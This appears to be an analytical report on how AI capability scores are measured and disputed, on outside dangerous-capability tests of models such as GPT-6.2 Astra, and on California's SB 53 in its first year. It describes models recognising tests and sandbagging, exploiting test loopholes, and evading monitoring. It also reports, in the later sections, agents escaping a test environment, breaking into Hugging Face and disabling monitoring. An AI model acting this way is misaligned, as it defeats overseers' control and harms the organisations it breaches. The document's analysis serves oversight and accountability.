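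A model can also do well because it has seen the questions before. Suppose a fifth of a test's questions were in its training data along with the answers. If the model remembers all of those and can solve half of the rest, it will score 60% instead of the 50% it would have scored without having seen any. OpenAI's second set of browser flaws was a good way to check for this because the flaws became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. McFadyen and colleagues had no such check for FrontierMath. They warn that the newer models may have trained on some of its public problems, so part of the apparent progress could come from memory.

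Scaffolds can also leak answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites researchers who found that one of the official scaffolds for τ-bench, the customer-service test, gave models worked examples that overlapped with the test. The researchers excluded that scaffold from their analysis.

### Repeated attempts

A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. With 22 tries, the chance of at least one success passes 90%. A developer could truthfully publish either 10% or 65% for the same model, and readers would get very different impressions of it.

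This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A model could also average 10% by always solving one task in ten and never solving the other nine, in which case extra attempts would not raise its score. Readers can distinguish the two cases only if the developer reports how often the model solved each task.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, with the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. With ten short runs, the average success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse, probably because hard mathematics takes long, continuous work. A score from ten attempts is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how long each attempt lasted.

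Scores also depend on whether the model is told that an answer was wrong. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers to the same question on Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 9 points without feedback and 25 points when the models were told after each submission whether it was correct. Attackers often get this kind of feedback from the attack itself, since an attack on a computer either works or doesn't. Someone relying on a model's advice about biology may wait weeks to find out whether it was right. A hacking test that gives feedback is therefore fairly realistic, whereas a biology test that does so could overstate the danger.

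### Humanity's First Exam

Counting the best of several attempts shows what a model can sometimes do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how often models get easy questions right every time. This Google test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four closely related variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

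The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success in four tries was enough, they scored 100%. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The best models were able to answer these questions but did not always do so. Across all 18 models, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest score ranged from 8 to 80 points.

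Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

A stricter rule inevitably lowers the score somewhat. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row 61% of the time. Models were also unusually likely to get these questions wrong, because each group began with a question that at least one of five leading models had answered wrongly in four tries. The 86% figure is therefore not an estimate of how consistently models handle ordinary easy tasks. Google keeps 432 of the 544 questions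 private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but harder for outsiders to judge how fair they are.

The results suggest that claims about danger and claims about safety need different scores, because an average over single tries can understate a model's dangerous abilities and overstate the reliability of its safeguards. An attacker can discard failed attempts and may need only one success, so a company that wants to show what its model could do in the wrong hands should report how often the model succeeds at least once in many tries. A single safeguard failure may also be enough for an attacker, so a company that claims its model refuses dangerous requests should report how often the model refuses every version of a request on every try.

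Failures at easy tasks are also weak evidence of the upper limit of a model's ability. For example, a model that miscounts coffee mugs may still be able to break into a company's network.

### What a clean result can rule out

Companies sometimes support a safety claim by reporting that a model never succeeded at a dangerous task. How much this proves depends on how many times the model tried. If a model fails in all of 30 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model with that rate would fail 30 times in a row about one time in 20 (0.905<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.05). To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 attempts without a success. This many attempts would take little compute for a short question but a lot for a simulated attack that uses 100 million tokens.

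The 9.5% limit also applies only to the test conditions. If the model had a poor scaffold or a small budget, even 300 failures would not show what it could do with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

Scores can instead be too high when a developer tests many variants and publishes the best result. Suppose it tries ten equally good versions of a model, or ten equally good prompts. Their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level. On a test of 100 questions where each version's true accuracy is 50%, one standard deviation is 5 points, so the developer would publish a score of about 58%. With 400 questions, the excess would be about 4 points, still as large as many advances that researchers report. The excess is smaller if the versions tend to get the same questions right and wrong.

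A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the best set-up with one set of questions and reporting its score on a separate set. Choosing the best set-up is reasonable when the aim is to find out how dangerous a model could be.

### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way during a test as it would elsewhere, and this assumption is becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly identify test questions as tests. In some experiments, models also scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. The researchers created that incentive, so the models may not behave this way in ordinary use. But companies publish the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, so a model could learn from its training data that high scores on dangerous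 tasks bring restrictions, even if nobody mentions this during a test.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that has built a coding assistant and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code. The company runs 1,000 tests and finds no insecure code. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time, whether or not it was being tested, it would almost certainly fail at least one test, so the company could lower its estimate of the chance of misalignment to less than one in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could recognise every test and behave well in all of them, it would always pass, so the company should keep its estimate at 50%, even after another million tests of the same kind.

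Real models probably lie between these extremes, since they recognise some tests and not others. A developer that reports a low score on a dangerous task may therefore not know whether the model lacks the ability or is holding back. OpenAI doubted that it could reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra, so a low score for that model would have been weak evidence of safety.

Models can also score too high by exploiting loopholes in a test instead of doing the task. Evaluators are designing tests to catch both problems. Bengio and colleagues report that early efforts have reduced these behaviours without eliminating them, and that penalising a model for them can teach it to evade monitoring instead.

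### What a reported score should include

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for test results. They based its contents on 52 papers on AI evaluation and on interviews with people who run or rely on tests. They then built a tool that fills in the record from public databases, and applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt wording or the token limit. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result for the same model and test, the outsiders' reports contained about 17% of the relevant details and the developers' contained none. The tool can only find what is in the databases, so some of the missing settings may appear in system cards. A reader comparing two companies' scores would still usually have to search for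 the missing settings.

Readers also cannot easily check one published score against another. Only one party had published a result for 98% of the combinations of model and test. In about half of the cases where several organisations had published results, their scores differed by more than the 5% margin the researchers allowed.

The proposed standards and the experiments together suggest that a developer should state at least the following with each important score:

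- the exact version of the model, and whether the company trained it further between the test and its release
- which safeguards were on, how often the model refused, and how the company counted refusals
- the scaffold and tools, and whether the company tried others
- the limits on tokens, time and number of steps, and whether the score was still rising when the model reached them
- how many attempts the model had at each task, whether it learned which ones had failed, and whether the score reflects the first attempt, the average, the best or all of them
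- the number of questions, how the company chose them, who or what graded the answers, and the margin of error
- what the company did to check whether the model had seen the questions in training
- how many versions of the model, prompts and tests the company tried before choosing what to publish
- any signs that the model recognised the test or held back
- who ran the test, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated it

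Most of these facts take only a line or two to report, and a company that has run a test properly will already have them. A few are more sensitive. The full prompts for a biology test could help people who want to cause harm, and a detailed description of a hacking scaffold could save an attacker some work. A company could withhold those details and still publish how many questions it asked and how many tries the model had.

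## Independent tests compared with company reports

Outsiders can check a company's score by running the test themselves. A different result does not prove that the company lied, because it may have tested another version of the model or given it more computation or better software. The best-known disputes are about scores that help sell a model. Outside checks on dangerous capabilities are rarer because they usually require access that only the developer can give.

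### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, it said the model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no other model had scored above 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems. OpenAI's result may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. That difference probably can't explain the whole gap. The public o3 solved 10% of Epoch's 290 problems, or 29, so if the larger set included all the earlier problems, the model solved at most 29 of those 180, or 16%. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs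 a different reasoning test, also said that the released o3 was not the model it had tested in December.

OpenAI had said at the time that the 25% score required aggressive computing settings, and its chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch's. The model OpenAI tested probably did achieve that score, but OpenAI never released that model to customers.

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and solutions. Under its contract, Epoch could not disclose this until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but outsiders had no way to check whether it kept that agreement.

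### Meta's Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena ranks models by having users compare two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the one they prefer. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

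Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement. It replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made the customization clearer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the launch. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been too high by luck, by about 20 points if each score had a typical random error of 10 points. Luck alone probably doesn't explain a fall of 30 places, so the tuning must have mattered more. Meta's score was more clearly misleading than o3's, because Meta used one model's popularity to promote another.

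### Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the "provider adapter", keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

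| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Standard harness: cost (rounded) | Provider adapter: score | Provider adapter: cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |

How long Astra reasoned strongly affected its score with the standard harness but had little effect with the adapter. More reasoning also made the test cheaper, because Astra needed fewer moves to solve each game.

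According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% figure, and OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work. The pattern continued in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% with the standard harness.

OpenAI had explained its objection to the standard harness before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company recalled being puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. Retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long conversations tripled its score. With these changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

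This argument is reasonable, since people playing the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago and customers can use the same two settings. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness with the higher score, but preserving a model's reasoning doesn't help unless the reasoning is good. The standard harness is still more useful for comparing companies, because it tests every model the same way. It also leaves room to measure progress. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard score rose by 7.6 points, while the adapter score could rise by only 0.1.

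The benchmark's owner recorded both scores and published them on launch day, which had not happened with o3 or Llama 4. Anyone who looked beyond OpenAI's announcement could therefore see how much the harness affected the score.

### The UK institute's hardest network

An important outside test of a dangerous capability supported the developer's account. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path in its earlier networks for models to find, but not in Zero Energy. It wanted to see whether a model could discover and exploit a path by itself, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

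| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to withstand the models for much longer.

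Twelve successes in 12 runs would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the true success rate were below about 78%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is slightly less certain because it leaves out unfinished runs, some of which might have failed.

The conditions favoured the attacker because the AI Security Institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. An ordinary customer using Astra against a well-guarded bank would face much greater obstacles.

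The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can either carry out new kinds of attack on a hardened target or exploit unknown flaws in many real systems. Zero Energy is good evidence of the first ability, although it is a single simulated network. It provides little evidence of the second.

Irregular was more reserved. It had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though it concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. On Irregular's smaller exercises, Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for Sol, 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%, and 52% in evading detection, up from 51%. Zero Energy had no active defenders, so it did not test evasion, where Irregular found almost no improvement. The two evaluators' findings are therefore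 consistent, and an attack on a closely watched network could still fail.

The institute's agreement with OpenAI also does not show that an outsider would have caught a mistake. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the release, but published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. If OpenAI had rated the model too low, customers would already have been using it by the time they found out.

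### When danger tests come out too low

It is harder to find a case in which an outsider proved that a developer's test had understated a model's danger. GPT-4 may be an early one. OpenAI's 2023 system card said the model had performed poorly at building exploits for software flaws. A year later, Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave GPT-4 tools and descriptions of 15 publicly known flaws, and reported that it exploited 13 of them, but only one without the descriptions. Their model could also search the web, where it might have found help. OpenAI's testers were probably right about the model as they had used it, but they hadn't shown what it could do with better tools.

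In 2025, GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking competitions, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. OpenAI did not rate any model High in cybersecurity until February 2026. The competition result is weak evidence that GPT-5 deserved that rating, because such competitions consist of self-contained puzzles, and a model can excel at those without being able to plan and complete a real attack.

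Outside tests can become outdated too. When the UK institute first tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed 3 of 10 runs of a 32-step simulated network attack. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. Chance could easily explain that difference, but the newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at attacking a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. A company that cited the first test after updating the model would understate the danger, even if the original result was correct.

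The ARC-AGI-3 dispute suggests how a test for dangerous capabilities could produce too low a score without anyone noticing. OpenAI investigated Sol's result because it was embarrassingly low for such a capable model, and found that two settings had caused it. If a biology test had the same fault, the company would welcome the low score and have less reason to look for a mistake.

### What outside evaluators depend on

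Developers largely decide how much outside evaluators can find out. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed three levels of access, intended to clarify the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive | When it might be suitable |
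|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see the probabilities of possible answers and some internal activity, and train the model further on their own data | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | See and change the model's internal states, and choose what further training rewards | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the test |

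Deeper access can reveal abilities that questioning alone would miss. Suppose a model gives a dangerous correct answer 1% of the time. An evaluator who asks 30 times has a 74% chance of never seeing it, while one who can read the probabilities the model assigns to short answers could detect it directly. Further training can bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally show, and examining its internal states may help expose sandbagging.

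Evaluators also need information about how the developer trained and tested the model. A list of the dangerous subjects in the model's training data would help them decide what to test. The developer could also share information about its own evaluations, from a yes-or-no assurance to full reports and transcripts. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than nothing, but it did not let METR judge the quality of OpenAI's tests.

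The EU's Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators often get much less. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

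A short deadline makes failures less informative than successes. The institute's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra were enough because the model usually broke in within a day. A model that needed a week would have failed every run, and the institute could not have distinguished it from a model that would never succeed. But a longer evaluation delays the launch, and the developer may keep changing the model during testing and release a version that differs from the one tested.

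Companies have real reasons to limit access. An evaluator could leak a method for bypassing safeguards, or use answer probabilities to infer a model's size and design. Staff also have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, setting accounts to expire, recording what evaluators do and appointing someone to coordinate with them. Banks and drug regulators already use similar precautions. The argument seems right for AL2, but AL3 would expose far more of a company's most valuable property, so few companies are likely to offer it soon.

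An evaluator can also review a developer's reasoning instead of testing the model. METR did this with Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Charnock and colleagues write in their paper on internal deployment that Anthropic gave METR existing internal materials and answered its written and spoken questions. In its first such review, published in October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not zero, but disputed parts of its argument.

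Existing documents are useful evidence because they weren't written to persuade a reviewer. But METR depended on Anthropic to choose the right documents and answer questions honestly. A review like this is more likely to expose a weak argument or a missing test than to discover a dangerous ability the company has missed.

METR published its own opinion, so readers could see where it disagreed. Not every evaluator can do this. Epoch's contract with OpenAI prevented it from revealing even who paid for a test. Non-disclosure agreements can protect trade secrets and dangerous details, but they should let evaluators publish their conclusions and disclose what access and payment they received.

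Companies also choose which outsiders get access to their models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that enthusiasts had been given early access to the model and sceptics had not. He was discussing early impressions, not formal danger tests, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission for its next test has a similar incentive to soften its criticism.

### Do commercial scores run high and danger scores low?

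In all three commercial disputes, the company promoted a higher score than the public model or the standard set-up achieved. That fits the economic prediction, but disputed cases are not a random sample. Customers and rivals can test a released model and have good reason to complain if it disappoints them, but hardly anyone except the developer will protest that a score is too low.

Suppose companies published 200 scores, 20 of them much too high and 20 much too low. If outsiders exposed 80% of the high scores and 10% of the low ones, the public would hear about 16 scores that were too high and two that were too low, even though both errors were equally common. The three disputes therefore show that companies sometimes publish flattering scores and how they produce them, but not how common such scores are.

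The public probably hears about too few of the cases in which companies' tests understate dangerous capabilities. Proving that a score is too low may require a model without safeguards, weeks of work and permission to publish, so the lack of proven cases is weak evidence that the tests are accurate. Even honest developers will tend to report scores that are too low, because a weak test can easily miss an ability, while a model that lacks the ability to break into a network will rarely do so by chance.

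The Astra results don't settle the question, because hacking ability also attracts customers. The ability to help with biological weapons mostly doesn't attract them, so it would be a better test, but none of these comparisons covers biology. Evaluators could learn more by picking a random sample of companies' published results, covering both commercial and dangerous capabilities, and repeating each test first with the company's settings and then with the best settings they could find. The first run would show whether the company had reported its result accurately, and the second would show whether it had tried hard enough to get the model's best performance.

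## California's law in its first year

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and most of what the public knows about how it works in practice comes from disputes over OpenAI. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking the law with several model releases. The state has investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and sued OpenAI over it, citing much older laws. The public record doesn't include anything companies have told the state in confidence. The Act requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymized summary of the incident reports it reviews, starting in January 2027.

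### GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, was more tentative, saying the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was treating it as High anyway and "activating the associated safeguards". The dispute is over which safeguards those were.

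The safeguards OpenAI describes in *Cyber Safety* mostly protect against malicious users. The company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to a weaker model, GPT-5.2.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without required protection against a different danger, misbehavior by the model itself. It read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as also requiring protection against a model rated High that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Sending a criminal's request to a weaker model does not stop the stronger model from misbehaving when it handles legitimate requests.

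OpenAI replied that it needed this protection only if high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without direction. According to Fortune, the company said it had used the system card to clarify what the framework meant. The Midas Project's answer, as Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, is that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so on its own reading the safeguard depends on a condition it can't reliably test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also concluded that the original wording was unambiguous.

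OpenAI broke no promise if its framework always meant what the company says it did. Otherwise, it used a system card to change a rule on the day the rule first mattered. Neither the attorney general nor a court appears to have decided which reading is correct. The question came up again in July, when some experts doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

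### The missing risk tiers

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to assess every new model in four categories and assign it a tier from one to three in each. The categories are hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards.

The Midas Project says OpenAI then published no tiers. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September did not mention the tiers. OpenAI told the reporters it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through system cards and frameworks. It added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, but this does not explain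 why the tiers were missing.

Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on whether it assigned tiers privately, which outsiders can't see but the attorney general could find out by asking. If it assigned none, it departed from its own framework, which SB 53 forbids. If it did assign them, it may have followed the framework, but SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments.

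The allegation is also stronger for some of the four categories than for others. Readers can work out the tier for hacking because OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework, and the top tier has the same definition. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation, so leaving it out of a system card probably doesn't breach the reporting duty. The allegation is strongest on loss of control, which the Act covers but which, as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess as a separate category.

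OpenAI reported in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, but could evade monitoring when told to. Readers could learn a good deal about the risk from this. But without a tier, nobody outside OpenAI could tell which safeguards it had promised for a model like Astra, or check that it had provided them.

### Google's unannounced model

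The Midas Project has raised a related question about Google. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance".

A Google spokesperson told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had tested the model further and found it safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, users had access to a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's evaluations. The inference is plausible but unproven. SB 53 requires a report with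 each new or "substantially modified" model, so a developer can delay reporting if it can describe a large improvement as a new mode of an old model.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI announced the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's agents had escaped an isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. The state later alleged that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

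SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. The law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and the attack did no harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

The Act's remaining category covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in belonged there only if the agents deceived OpenAI rather than simply escaping its notice. A later discovery looks closer to this category. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI may have reported this to the state as a critical safety incident, but such reports are confidential.

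Federal law left the same gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data leaks and investors lose nothing.

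OpenAI therefore announced the incident without an AI-specific law requiring it to, but it was under some pressure to do so because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and could have described it publicly. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. They may have looked for such cases only after reading about OpenAI's, or they may have already known about them and found disclosure easier after a rival had done it. Economic theory would predict the second explanation, but the timing fits both.

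Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed the law's narrowness on Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major developer to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger security throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

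OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face incident and also near misses, since the behaviour only has to be capable of causing a breach. But it would exclude an attack on the developer's own systems. California alleges that OpenAI's agents carried out such an attack and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. Like the current law, OpenAI's definition would also exclude the discovery of a dangerous new ability.

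The proposal would have burdened OpenAI relatively little, because the company had already disclosed its worst known incident and the new duties would also bind its rivals. That doesn't make it a bad proposal, but OpenAI made it ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills, which left almost no time to act on it in 2026.

### The investigation and the lawsuit

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in September. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. When he announced it, he said his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, quotes him as saying he was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well.

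Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes three main allegations:

- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.
- It misled the public by claiming that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own policies.
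- It obstructed the investigation. OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of them all. It answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found. It said it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. It also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, which is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and the state's claims remained allegations.

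The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the unfair-competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws. The older laws have some advantages for the attorney general. A nuisance claim doesn't require an event to fit SB 53's definition of an incident, and the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices as well as pay.

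Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. A court would have to find 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. The total will depend heavily on what counts as one violation, which could be each misleading statement or each person who might have read it.

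Four advocacy groups had sued four days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so private groups have to use another law.

Both lawsuits rely heavily on the companies' own disclosures. The groups cite a statement in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The state cites OpenAI's October report about disabled monitoring, as well as a paper published a month later in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Holding companies responsible for what they know is reasonable, but a developer's lawyers could advise against publishing the next such paper. Kolt and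 colleagues proposed protecting honest reports from liability to prevent this, but SB 53 offers no protection that broad.

### What companies did differently

A change that followed SB 53 was not necessarily caused by it. Several of the most important ones have at least one other explanation.

| What the company did | Reason to credit SB 53 | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" just before January 2026 | Anthropic wrote it for the law | None obvious |
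| OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 | OpenAI wrote it partly for the law | The EU's power to fine developers began in August |
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 | Enforceable promises carry a new legal risk | Anthropic cited competition, unclear thresholds and politics, and had kept the promise in a separate, voluntary policy |
| OpenAI suspended some work on Astra and isolated its testing in August 2026 | The law requires developers to follow their frameworks | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
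| OpenAI created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour | The attorney general was investigating | Public criticism after the break-in |

SB 53's clearest effect was to make developers produce documents, and the evidence that it changed their safeguards is much weaker. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*, emphasizes that OpenAI acted on Astra under its own rules, which predate the law. The biggest changes followed an incident that SB 53 didn't cover.

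The compliance documents also differ from the voluntary ones. Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance document as much less detailed than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic can therefore break its more detailed policy without legal consequences, while the compliance document is so vague that the company could hardly violate it. OpenAI likewise says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. If SB 53 enforces only the Governance Framework, a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would now be harder to bring, though a company that misled the public about either document could still be liable.

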